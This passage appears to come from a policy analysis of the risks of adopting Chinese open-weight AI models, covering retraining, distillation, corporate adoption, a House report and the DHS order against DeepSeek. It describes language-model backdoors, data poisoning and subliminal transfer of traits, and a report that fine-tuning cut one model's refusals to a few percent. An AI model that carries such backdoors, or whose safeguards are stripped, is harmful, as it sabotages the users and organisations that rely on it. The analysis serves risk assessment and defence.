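It is also hard to tell whether retraining has removed a backdoor. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) shows that even when the original attack stops working, the trigger may still have some effect, or the model may start responding to a different trigger. The paper proposes a training method meant to prevent both. Researchers can check for these problems because they planted the backdoor themselves. A retrainer that suspects an unknown backdoor can't even test whether the original attack still works, so it may not know whether it has removed one.

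### From fine-tuning to a fresh start

"Retrained" can describe anything from an afternoon's fine-tuning to a completely new model, and the differences matter more than the retrainer's name.

| Method | Example | What the new model inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 | Nearly everything in the original weights, probably including any backdoor |
| Heavy continued training | Singapore's Qwen-based model of 2025 | The original weights, changed more, with any backdoor possibly weaker |
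| Training a different model on the foreign model's outputs | DeepSeek's Llama-based version of R1 | Habits that appear in the outputs, and sometimes hidden traits |
| Training from scratch on disclosed data | Apertus, a Swiss model | Nothing from the foreign model, but any poison in the data |

Nobody has published a test of whether a backdoor would survive continued training on the scale of Singapore's. The program used about 1,200 times as much text as the control experiment that left every backdoor working, so that experiment is a poor guide to what would happen at this scale. Souly and colleagues saw one of their backdoors weaken slowly, which is mildly encouraging. Some commercial products are in a similar position. Cursor's coding model Composer 2, for example, started from Kimi K2.5 and also went through continued training.

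Distillation means training a different model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the foreign model, the teacher. Behavior that is visible in the teacher's answers can easily pass to the student. For example, DeepSeek made some of its smaller R1 models by training Llama, an American model from Meta, on R1's outputs. Rager and colleagues found that the original Llama would discuss topics that China censors, while the DeepSeek version with 70 billion parameters refused.

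A model can pass some traits to another through training data that shows no visible sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to leave only plain numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterward. In other experiments, models became hostile or deceptive after training on filtered numbers from a misaligned model.

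The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, or nearly the same. When Cloud and colleagues used a student built on a different base model, the effect mostly disappeared. They also proved a simplified version of the result. If the teacher is one small training step away from the shared starting weights, training the student to imitate it on any inputs can't move the student away from the teacher and will generally move it closer. With different starting weights, the same adjustments don't change the model's behavior in the same way.

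A company that trains a Llama model (the student) on answers from Qwen (the teacher) therefore needs to worry mainly about what those answers contain. A backdoor would probably not pass to the student unless the prompts contained the trigger, because otherwise the teacher would never display the behavior. But a hostile developer could have trained the teacher to slip poisoned examples into ordinary answers. If 250 examples were enough, as in the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the company's filters would have to catch one answer in 2,000 in a set of 500,000.

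A company that trains one Qwen model on another's answers has more reason to worry if the two models share their starting weights. The main experiments in *Subliminal Learning* tested general traits, not behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, so it is uncertain how well a backdoor would transfer through this kind of training.

MAI-DS-R1 is unusual because Microsoft used R1 itself to write the reasoning and answers in its training data. The model already had R1's weights, so it could not pick up anything new from R1's answers. But training a model on its own style of answer probably changes it less than training it on answers from an unrelated source, so the retraining is less likely to remove a backdoor by accident.

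Singapore's 2026 model also combines two methods. The program started with the weights of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it to imitate a much larger Qwen model. Because the two models differ in size, they can't share starting weights, so subliminal transfer is less of a concern. The program still relied on Alibaba for both the starting weights and the model it imitated.

Training a model from scratch removes the foreign developer from the process, but it is enormously expensive. Microsoft did this in 2026 with MAI-Thinking-1. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* reports that the company trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens without distilling another developer's model, partly because it believes that distilled models inherit design choices from the models they learn from. But Microsoft didn't publish a full list of its data, and much of it came from the web, where anyone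 could have planted text meant to sabotage a model. An adopter no longer has to trust DeepSeek, but still has to trust Microsoft's account of how it made the model.

If a model's training data is public, outsiders can check it for poisoning. The Swiss universities behind Apertus published its training data, and AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* collection includes a version built on Apertus as well as several built on Google's Gemma. Users in the region who distrust Qwen can choose one of these instead, but the Apertus version has only 8 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the main Qwen version. Publishing the data doesn't prove that it is clean, since 250 poisoned documents are hard to find among billions. But if someone discovers a poisoning method, researchers can search the data for signs of it.

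### What an adopter gets from the retrainer

A trusted retrainer can serve as the accountable supplier that a downloaded model lacks, under a contract with the adopter that covers repairs, warnings and some kinds of damage. The retrainer can also host the model in the adopter's country and test it again.

Most of these benefits don't depend on retraining. Foley (2025) reports in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* that Microsoft was already offering the original R1 in January 2025, with automated red-teaming and security scanning. In a Microsoft post, Kakar (2025) promised service guarantees and security commitments to customers who used R1 through Microsoft. A company that mainly wants a contract and a domestic host can get both without waiting for a retrained version.

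Support for a retrained model can also end. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page, no provider on that service has offered the model since December 12, 2025, about eight months after its release. Adopters can keep running the weights themselves, but they lose much of what they wanted from a trusted supplier. The payment company should ask how long a retrainer will support its model, and whether it would move customers to a different base model if someone found a backdoor in the current one.

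The value of a second audit depends on what it tests for. If the retrainer searches for backdoors independently and is as good at finding them as the payment company's own auditors, a clean result would lower the company's estimate from 2.1 to 0.8 percent. With $50 million at stake, that reduction would be worth about $26,000 to the company in the first year. If the retrainer tests only for censorship, harmful answers and general ability, as Microsoft did in its published tests of MAI-DS-R1, the estimate stays at 2.1 percent.

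A party that retrains a model can't document how the original was trained. Microsoft can account for the 460,000 examples it used for retraining, but it can't say which documents DeepSeek used, who chose them or what DeepSeek rewarded. The derivative's provenance record therefore has to include the original model, even if the derivative's name doesn't mention it. Whether a government order against the original also covers the derivative is a separate, legal question.

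The payment company should choose a retrained model based on which fault the retrainer fixed. If its analysts need summaries of news about Taiwan, MAI-DS-R1 is a better choice than R1. If it wants an agent that can issue refunds, it should put the same limits on MAI-DS-R1's credentials and network access as on R1's.

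## Why Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash used Chinese models

Three American companies have faced a real version of the payment company's choice. Airbnb, the home rental platform, uses Alibaba's Qwen models in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, retrained one of Moonshot's Kimi models and sold it under its own name. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

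Most public information about these choices comes from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, whose chairmen want American companies to depend less on Chinese AI. The committees collected good evidence about why companies use these models, but much weaker evidence that the models endanger the companies that run them.

### What each company used

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). His reason was that Qwen is "fast and cheap", as Jones reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026).

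Airbnb told investigators that it runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Such conversations naturally include addresses, travel dates and disputes about money. Like the payment company's refund agent, the assistant reads messages from anyone, so the damage a backdoor could do depends on whether the assistant can issue refunds or change bookings.

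Anysphere released its coding model, Composer 2, in March 2026 and said it performed about as well as top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Anysphere disclosed only later that it had built the model on Kimi. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the House report as saying that this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, a company that had decided against Chinese models could have unknowingly been running one on its own source code.

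DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company reported the 25 model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the three companies' uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The inventory work is presumably DoorDash's.

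Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. That fits with downloading the weights, and it means neither company was likely to be sending customers' data through a Chinese developer's paid API. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data directly to China.

Less is known about how the companies tested the models. In an April 29 letter, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China asked Airbnb whether it had evaluated the weights' security before deployment. They also asked whether anyone independent had audited the weights for backdoors and, if not, whether Airbnb had discussed an audit. The committees later reviewed the companies' internal evaluation records, so the companies tested the models in some way, but the accounts by Bot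 Mutiny, IANS and Smalley mention no search for backdoors.

Even a clean check of 10,000 outputs would have left room for about 100 bad ones a day at Airbnb's volume.

### How much cheaper?

According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in late summer 2026 scored three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests, and its list price was 60 percent of the leader's. The report puts it two points below Anthropic's Fable 5, at 30 percent of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the scores come from an outside firm and the prices from the vendors.

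These prices are per token, but a company needs to compare the cost of finished tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a closed model costs $3 per million tokens and one of Airbnb's support exchanges or summaries takes 5,000 tokens. Each task then costs 1.5 cents. An open model at 30 percent of the price costs about half a cent per task, saving roughly one cent, or $1.3 million a year at Airbnb's volume. If the open model needs twice as many tokens, the saving falls to about $700,000 a year. If it also costs 60 percent of the closed model's price per token instead of 30 percent, it costs more per task than the closed model.

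A million dollars is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, and Airbnb gains far more than that from using any competent model. According to Raymond James analysts cited in Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026), Airbnb's AI resolved about 40 percent of support issues without a person in the latest quarter, up from 33 percent the quarter before. The cost of support per booking fell 17 percent in a year, largely because of AI. Those figures compare AI with human staff, so they aren't evidence for choosing Qwen over an American model.

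The comparison with flagship models also overstates Airbnb's saving, because American companies sell smaller, cheaper closed models that can summarize a phone call.

The model's price matters much more to Anysphere. A coding agent rereads large amounts of code at every step, so a busy programmer might use 100 million tokens a month. At the same illustrative prices, that costs Anysphere $300 with the closed model and $90 with the open one. If the programmer pays $100 a month, Anysphere loses $200 with the closed model and makes $10 with the open one, before paying for training or staff. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding tools, so Anysphere pays its competitors when it buys their models.

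### Speed, customization and a choice of suppliers

Chesky's other reason was speed. A smaller model generally answers faster on the same hardware, and a customer waiting in a chat will notice the difference. Airbnb hasn't published response times showing how large the advantage is.

Customization is probably the stronger reason. Airbnb trained one of its Qwen versions further, only to summarize support cases. A small model trained for one job can match a much larger general model at that job, and the company keeps the trained model. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that NVIDIA organized in July 2026, argues more generally that customers want to avoid being locked into a single provider and losing the capabilities they have built up. NVIDIA has an interest in this argument because it sells chips, which everyone who self-hosts needs.

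Several closed providers also let customers fine-tune their models, but the customized model stays on the provider's computers and the provider can retire it. DoorDash already uses downloaded models from several developers, so no single developer can raise its price much or cut off the whole company.

### Are American open models good enough?

The House chairmen themselves think American developers haven't matched the Chinese combination of price, performance and flexibility. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines, as American options.

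A tenth-place model may be good enough for many jobs. Mozilla estimates that closed models lead open ones mainly on tasks that would take a person 8 to 12 hours, and that either kind can handle shorter tasks. Summarizing a support call is a short task, so Airbnb could probably train an American open model to do it about as well, though it would have to test this on its own cases. Anysphere's customers want agents that can work alone for hours, so the difference between first and tenth place matters much more for Composer 2.

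DoorDash said it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately. It didn't say the replacements would be American, but its answer suggests that few of its uses depend on something only a Chinese model can do.

Airbnb may soon have another option. The Information's *Airbnb Reveals New Details of Chesky’s Secretive AI Startup* reports that in November Airbnb disclosed an agreement that could let it invest in an AI startup Chesky controls and license the startup's technology. Dina (2026) adds in *Airbnb can buy into Chesky’s AI lab as revenue grows 19%* that Airbnb's chief technology officer also holds a stake in the startup. If Airbnb compares the startup's models with Qwen, someone who holds no stake in it should make the choice.

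### The House report of November 20, 2026

The committees began with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and added DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the staff. The 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, has five main findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose these models for their cost, customization and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative.
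3. Much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help by selling training data.
4. Beijing deliberately uses open weights to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and their behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

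The first two reasons are well supported, and the companies' own answers are the best evidence for them. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) adds that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 percent of the tokens Americans sent through OpenRouter in August 2026. OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most companies do, so the figure probably doesn't hold for the whole economy. But it also leaves out everyone who hosts open-weight models themselves.

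The third finding draws on a September advisory in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. This is mainly a grievance of the American developers, but it matters to adopters if the copies lack the original models' safeguards, as the chairmen suggested, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*.

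For the fourth finding, the House Homeland Security Committee cites an order from China's cabinet to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the state's support for developers that lose money. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is less sure that Beijing has settled on a strategy, because Xi Jinping has called for both openness and control. Even if the committees are right that Beijing wants other countries to depend on its models, that isn't evidence of sabotage. A government that wants this dependence to last for decades has a good reason to keep backdoors out of its models, since one proven backdoor would drive customers away. But dependence would also make a backdoor more valuable in a war, so the finding could raise or lower an adopter's prior probability of sabotage.

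The 12 recommendations fall into five groups: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation, and setting lasting rules with allies. The chairmen want the government to use American open-weight models and give their developers access to federal computers. They also propose a provenance standard, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluations of Chinese models. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

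### What supports Finding 5

The committees combined two claims in Finding 5, that Chinese models are becoming more dangerous and that ordinary tests may miss how they behave.

There is strong evidence that attackers can use Chinese open-weight models for cyberattacks. An American AI developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks on its own. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Bot Mutiny reports that an estimated $4,400 of work cut the Zhipu model's refusals from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. The committees also cite reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

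None of this is a reason for Airbnb to stop using Qwen. Criminals can download the Zhipu model whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen, and running only American models on its own servers does not make a bank in Seoul any safer from them.

The second claim does concern adopters. The publicly described evidence for it comes from studies like CrowdStrike's, which examined code written for politically sensitive customers. An ordinary acceptance test can miss the differences these studies found, because few companies would think to vary the customer's name and repeat each prompt hundreds of times. But the researchers used that method, which is neither secret nor expensive, so this part of the finding is a better argument for improving ordinary evaluations than for giving up on them.

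The studies also tested code, while Airbnb's models handle complaints. Airbnb could run a similar test by giving its assistant the same complaint from a guest in Taipei and a guest in Shanghai, a few hundred times each, and comparing the answers.

In their April letter, the chairmen went beyond the evidence by arguing that Qwen must have "identical structural vulnerabilities" to DeepSeek's model because the same Chinese content rules apply to both. Booz Allen's result for Kimi K2.5, published in May, contradicted that reasoning. The result is also mildly reassuring for Cursor's customers because Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, although Anysphere's own training could have changed the model's behavior. Hirundo and Booz Allen both later found a gap in Qwen3-Coder, which gives the chairmen's suspicion of Qwen some support. Airbnb would still need to test the versions it runs.

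The committees also found that a Chinese military training center had asked for DeepSeek in a July tender, and that another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. They noted that major American companies use some of the same model families. The military requests show that the models are useful to an army, but they are weak evidence about whether the models released abroad contain a backdoor, because a developer could give its own military a copy without one.

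### Who wrote the report, and who disagrees

Two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, produced the report. Only they signed the letter to Airbnb, and they sent copies to the committees' senior Democrats. Moolenaar told Jones on the day the first letters went out that these models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", so he had reached a conclusion before the companies answered.

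The committees also seem not to have settled on an aim. On July 31 both published what they presented as the same passage from the letter to DoorDash. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) says federal policy should "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models, while the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) says it should "reduce" that reliance. A company that self-hosts carefully might pass scrutiny, but its reliance on a Chinese model would still be a problem if the goal is to reduce such reliance.

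The committees consulted American frontier developers, which lose sales to cheap Chinese models, and Anthropic demonstrated its Mythos model to committee members in May. The developers' commercial interest is a reason to check their claims, but the chairmen didn't simply adopt that interest, since their first group of recommendations would create cheap American open models that compete with the closed ones. The report's classified annex may contain better evidence, but an adopter can't use it.

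The public knows the companies' side mostly from the committees' summaries. None of the three immediately answered Smalley's request for comment, and Airbnb and Anysphere hadn't immediately answered Jones in April. The companies told the committees that the models run in the United States, that no money goes to China, and that most uses are easy to replace, which is a reasonable case. The committees called their talks with Airbnb and Anysphere "productive". Bot Mutiny, which read roughly the first 20 pages, found no allegation that any of the three had broken a law.

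Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that favors a hard line on China, told Smalley that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. Airbnb's decision to host Qwen in the United States is some evidence against this, though the company may also have done so for ordinary privacy reasons. Uren thinks obstructing Chinese models won't work without a good domestic alternative, which is also one of the report's main points.

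Other critics object to restrictions on open models in general. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems aren't inherently less secure than closed ones, and that rules penalizing them would favor the companies that sell closed models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, compares the campaign against Chinese AI to the one against TikTok, and notes that Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, was the only leading American lab that hadn't signed NVIDIA's letter after OpenAI and Google did. Both sides have clear commercial interests, but these don't determine whether the weights are safe.

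### Costs that arrive after adoption

A company can keep using a model it has already downloaded under the original license, but an upgrade may come with new terms. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Airbnb and DoorDash are probably large enough to be covered, in which case they could pay, keep an aging model or switch to another developer. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

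A license can also impose vague duties. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes a Tencent license that forbids any use that "disrespects the social ethics and moral standards of other countries or regions". CEPA's Seth Hays warns that this ban could cover a truthful answer about Taiwan, and that Chinese courts would hear any dispute. A lawsuit against an American company over a chatbot's answer seems unlikely, but a company's lawyers should read the license before its engineers build on the model.

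Tracing which models are in use is hard, even inside one company. DoorDash counts only model families that cost it at least $5,000, so it misses cheaper uses. Cost is a poor guide to risk, because a small model that costs $50 a month could process customers' complaints or have access to a password. Tracing a model through suppliers is even harder, as Cursor's customers discovered. The payment company should require its software vendors to give notice before they change base models.

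DoorDash estimated that it could take up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. For illustration, two engineers each paid $250,000 a year would cost $250,000 over six months, more than half of the payment company's annual saving. The delay could be a bigger problem than the expense. If a researcher published a working trigger for that model, DoorDash would have to either keep running a model it knew was compromised or switch off part of its system until the replacement was ready.

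Finally, customers and governments can change which models a company is allowed to use. If Congress adopted the chairmen's proposal on contract work, a software company with one federal contract might have to remove Chinese models from the tools its programmers use for that contract, including any Cursor model built from Kimi. In November, the Trump administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to publicize the models' risks. Under either measure, companies could still use the models but might lose customers who object to them.

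### What the companies have no reason to count

A careful company would weigh the saving against all of these costs and its own expected loss from a backdoor. Qwen could easily be the better choice for Airbnb's summaries, since the model is hosted in the United States and kept away from payments. The same seems true of DoorDash's uses, where the model is easy to replace. Composer 2 is the hardest case, because the code it writes stays in other companies' products after those companies stop using the model.

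Much of the possible harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision. Airbnb's guests don't choose the model that reads their messages. Anysphere would lose business if Composer 2 wrote sabotaged code, but the companies that shipped that code, and their customers, would suffer most of the damage.

The companies also have little reason to consider the losses that all users of one model could suffer at once. Cursor adds to that danger because Anysphere chose one base model for every customer who used Composer 2. DoorDash uses a variety of models, which limits the damage that any one of them could do to DoorDash, but not the damage to the economy if thousands of other companies run the same few popular models.

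Companies choosing a model also overlook some benefits to others. Every company that adopts a cheap open model puts pressure on the prices of closed ones, which helps companies that would never run Chinese weights. A government that counted only the shared danger would restrict too much. To weigh that danger against the benefits, it would need to know how many companies depend on each base model and for what. The committees took seven months to find this out for three companies.

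## The order removing DeepSeek from US civilian agencies

A government can decide what runs on its own computers without knowing how many companies depend on Chinese models. On July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which required US civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had. The order became public on October 20, when the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published a notice of it as document 2026-21447.

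The order makes sense for DeepSeek's app and online services, which send data to China. DHS gave a much weaker case against running the weights on an agency's own offline server. But most alternatives to a ban would do even less about a backdoor that no test can find.

### What agencies have to do

DHS used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government bar a supplier from federal systems without passing a new law. The act created a council that reviews suppliers and recommends orders. According to a federal rule on GovInfo, a White House budget office official chairs the council, and its members come from DHS, the Defense, Justice and Commerce Departments, and other agencies. The secretary of homeland security decides whether to issue an order for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for the military, and the director of national intelligence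 for the intelligence agencies. The intelligence director's office issued the first public order in September 2025, against the security company Acronis, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

The act covers the risk that someone will tamper with a product, so DHS didn't have to prove that anyone had sabotaged a DeepSeek model.

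According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order requires agencies to keep DeepSeek and its affiliates out of their purchasing, including lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems immediately or ask for an exception. The removal requirement matters more for open-weight models, because employees can download them without buying anything.

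*Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the order binds 102 agencies, including the Treasury and State Departments, and that none had publicly disclosed using DeepSeek in its operations. The immediate cost is therefore probably small, but agencies still have to search their software for DeepSeek. If each spent 500 hours searching at $100 an hour (illustrative figures), the total would be about $5 million, even if none found it.

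The order doesn't apply to the agencies' national security systems, and private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). But a standard contract clause forbids federal contractors to supply or use a banned product in performing a contract, according to *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a guide to the Acronis order by the law firm PilieroMazza. Every federal contract issued after December 4, 2023 must include that clause, according to National Law Review. If a contractor's programmer asks DeepSeek to explain an error message in code for an agency, that could count as use.

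An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days after the order was issued. The application must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission, and describe any other protections the agency would use. CISA approves or refuses the request, so the agency's own authorizing official can no longer accept the risk alone.

Bot Mutiny notes that the notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days. If they began on July 24, the deadline was September 22, four weeks before the notice was published. If they began on the publication date, October 20, agencies have until December 19. The agencies presumably received the order in July, but a company selling them software that contains DeepSeek may not have known that its customers needed to apply.

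Until agencies finish removing DeepSeek, DHS encourages them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, add logging and controls against data theft, and flag unusual activity. These are good measures for an app that sends data abroad. They might also catch a self-hosted agent that tries to upload files, but they wouldn't catch a misleading summary or a flaw planted in code.

### Four reasons about data and the app, one about the weights

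DHS wrote that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors", as reported by Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*. Bot Mutiny's account of the order contains five main reasons:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government's cyber and intelligence services broad access to private companies' infrastructure.
- People who create an account on a DeepSeek-hosted service give the company personal information, and it may also track them.
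- Prompts from government employees or vendors may carry sensitive data to China.
- DeepSeek's iPhone app has "multiple critical vulnerabilities", according to outside security research.
- The models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

Suppose the research office from the earlier example had chosen DeepSeek to summarize public documents. It runs the weights on its own server with no outside connection, so no prompts leave the building. Nobody there has a DeepSeek account or the iPhone app. The first four reasons therefore don't apply to this office.

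The fifth does, but it is weak. Malware ordinarily means a malicious program, and the office can scan the downloaded files for one. "Vulnerabilities" fairly describes CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek-based agents were much easier to hijack than American ones, but a hijacked summarizer without tools or a network connection can only write a bad summary. A backdoor might also count as a "security vulnerability", though DHS doesn't use the word "backdoor" in that sentence. Any model, Chinese or American, "may contain" one.

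The sources DHS cites include DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and a security firm's analysis of the iPhone app. The policy and the app analysis do not concern the weights. DHS also reviewed the council's evidence, which may be stronger, but outsiders cannot judge it.

A broad ban still has advantages. It is easier for an agency to check that it has no DeepSeek models than to check that every copy is offline, and Anthropic's misconfigured tests show that people can be wrong for a long time about whether a system is offline. A single decision also means that 102 agencies don't each have to guess a foreign government's intentions.

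The order's biggest weakness as a defense against sabotage is that it names only one developer. The research office could comply by replacing DeepSeek's weights with those of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba also has servers in China and is subject to the same intelligence law, and two Qwen models have behaved suspiciously in tests.

### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". DHS apparently left this phrase undefined, so agencies have to work out which products it includes before they can track them. In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) calls tracking such products a major challenge.

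| Product | Does the order cover it? | Could it carry DeepSeek's backdoor, if there is one? |
|---|---|---|
| R1 hosted by an American cloud company | Yes | Yes |
| MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's retrained version of R1 | Almost certainly | Probably |
| The Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs | Yes, as DeepSeek's own product | Possibly, through the training examples |
| An American company's model trained on DeepSeek's outputs | Unclear | Probably not, unless the outputs contained poisoned examples |
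| A payroll program whose programmers used DeepSeek | Unclear | No, but its code could contain a planted flaw |

Including Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 in the order is reasonable if the concern is sabotage, because light retraining leaves most of the original DeepSeek weights nearly unchanged. Preventing data from reaching China would not justify including it, since the model doesn't need DeepSeek's servers. An agency that chose it to get an American supplier would still have to remove it or apply for an exception.

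A model trained on DeepSeek's outputs is harder to classify. On a narrow reading, "DeepSeek implementation" covers only products that contain a working copy of a DeepSeek model, so an American model with its own weights would be allowed. On a broad reading, a company that ran DeepSeek to produce training data has "developed" its model "using" DeepSeek, so agencies must remove the model.

The broad reading would be nearly impossible to apply. An agency would have to know the training data of every model it uses, including closed American models whose developers keep that data secret. People also post chatbots' answers online, so almost any model trained on recent web text has probably learned from some written by DeepSeek. The payroll program's vendor may likewise not know which tools its programmers used two years ago.

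DHS could settle most of these cases by defining a covered derivative as a model whose weights began as DeepSeek's, since a backdoor is most likely to spread through copied weights. A model trained deliberately and mainly on DeepSeek's outputs could get a separate review. The agency would ask how the developer filtered those outputs and whether the two models started from the same weights. The payroll program's code needs a security test, as it would no matter who wrote it.

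Even a good definition depends on vendors naming their base models, which Anysphere at first didn't do for Composer 2.

### Narrower rules for spy agencies and in South Korea

In December 2025, Congress had already ordered the director of national intelligence to write standards requiring intelligence agencies and their contractors to remove DeepSeek from national security systems. Section 6604 of the annual defense authorization act, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, gave the director 60 days to produce the first version.

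Section 6604 applies to far more sensitive computers than the DHS order does, but it covers less of DeepSeek's technology. It bans "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". Downloaded weights may not count as an application, and MAI-DS-R1, which Microsoft retrained, is even less likely to. Read literally, the two measures could require the Agriculture Department to delete MAI-DS-R1 but let an intelligence agency keep it. The intelligence director can presumably set stricter rules, and a careful authorizing official would refuse the model anyway, but the mismatch suggests that Congress was thinking mainly of the app.

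The law is better than the DHS order in one respect, because it requires exceptions for research and national security, with protections for each. Under the order, agencies have to request an exception. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so it may need CISA's permission to test the next DeepSeek model on its own machines. CISA would probably agree, but government testers shouldn't have to wait for permission to look for a backdoor.

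South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025. According to The Korea Times, the government was worried about data collection and leaks, which again concern the online service more than the weights. Virginia, Texas and New York also have state bans.

### China's reply

The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded on October 20. Bot Mutiny quotes its spokesperson, Mao Ning, as accusing the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) reports a promise to protect Chinese companies' "legitimate rights and interests". DeepSeek didn't immediately answer a request for comment, although the headline of Chan's article attributes the ministry's response to the company.

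China's Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory and demanded that Washington revoke it, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). The ministry threatened "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harms China's interests. It cited China's cybersecurity and privacy laws as evidence that Chinese companies protect their users.

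Those laws don't address DHS's main concern, which is what the Chinese state could demand from DeepSeek. The charge of discrimination is stronger for the weights, because DHS's only published reason for distrusting them would apply to any developer's model. Still, a government has no obligation to use a foreign supplier's products, and it can reasonably be stricter with a supplier that a rival state can compel.

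China may also restrict access to its models. According to Chan, Beijing proposed export limits on certain advanced AI models a week before the order became public. An agency or company that built a system around the next Chinese model could lose access to upgrades if either government restricted them.

### Alternatives to exclusion

Most critics of a wider ban doubt that the government could enforce one. Fedasiuk notes that DeepSeek and Qwen are available from dozens of websites and that developers can reach their APIs through intermediaries. A ban broad enough to work would also cover thousands of derivatives whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services. The table compares excluding the models from government systems with the main alternatives.

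| Measure | Can the government enforce it? | Main cost | Speech-law objection | Effect on a backdoor that no test can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from government systems | Mostly, on its own computers | Searches and replacements | Weak | Removes it from those systems |
| Public testing and standards | Yes, through contracts | About $60 million a year for testing | Weak while voluntary | None |
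| Certification | Yes, for those who want the certificate | A new audit for each version | Weak while voluntary | None, and it may create false confidence |
| Disclosure of a model's origin | Only if companies know and tell the truth | Tracing models, lost customers | Serious for loaded labels | Speeds up removal after someone finds it |
| Minimum standards for cloud hosts | Yes, because there are few large hosts | Fewer hosted models | Depends on the standard | None |
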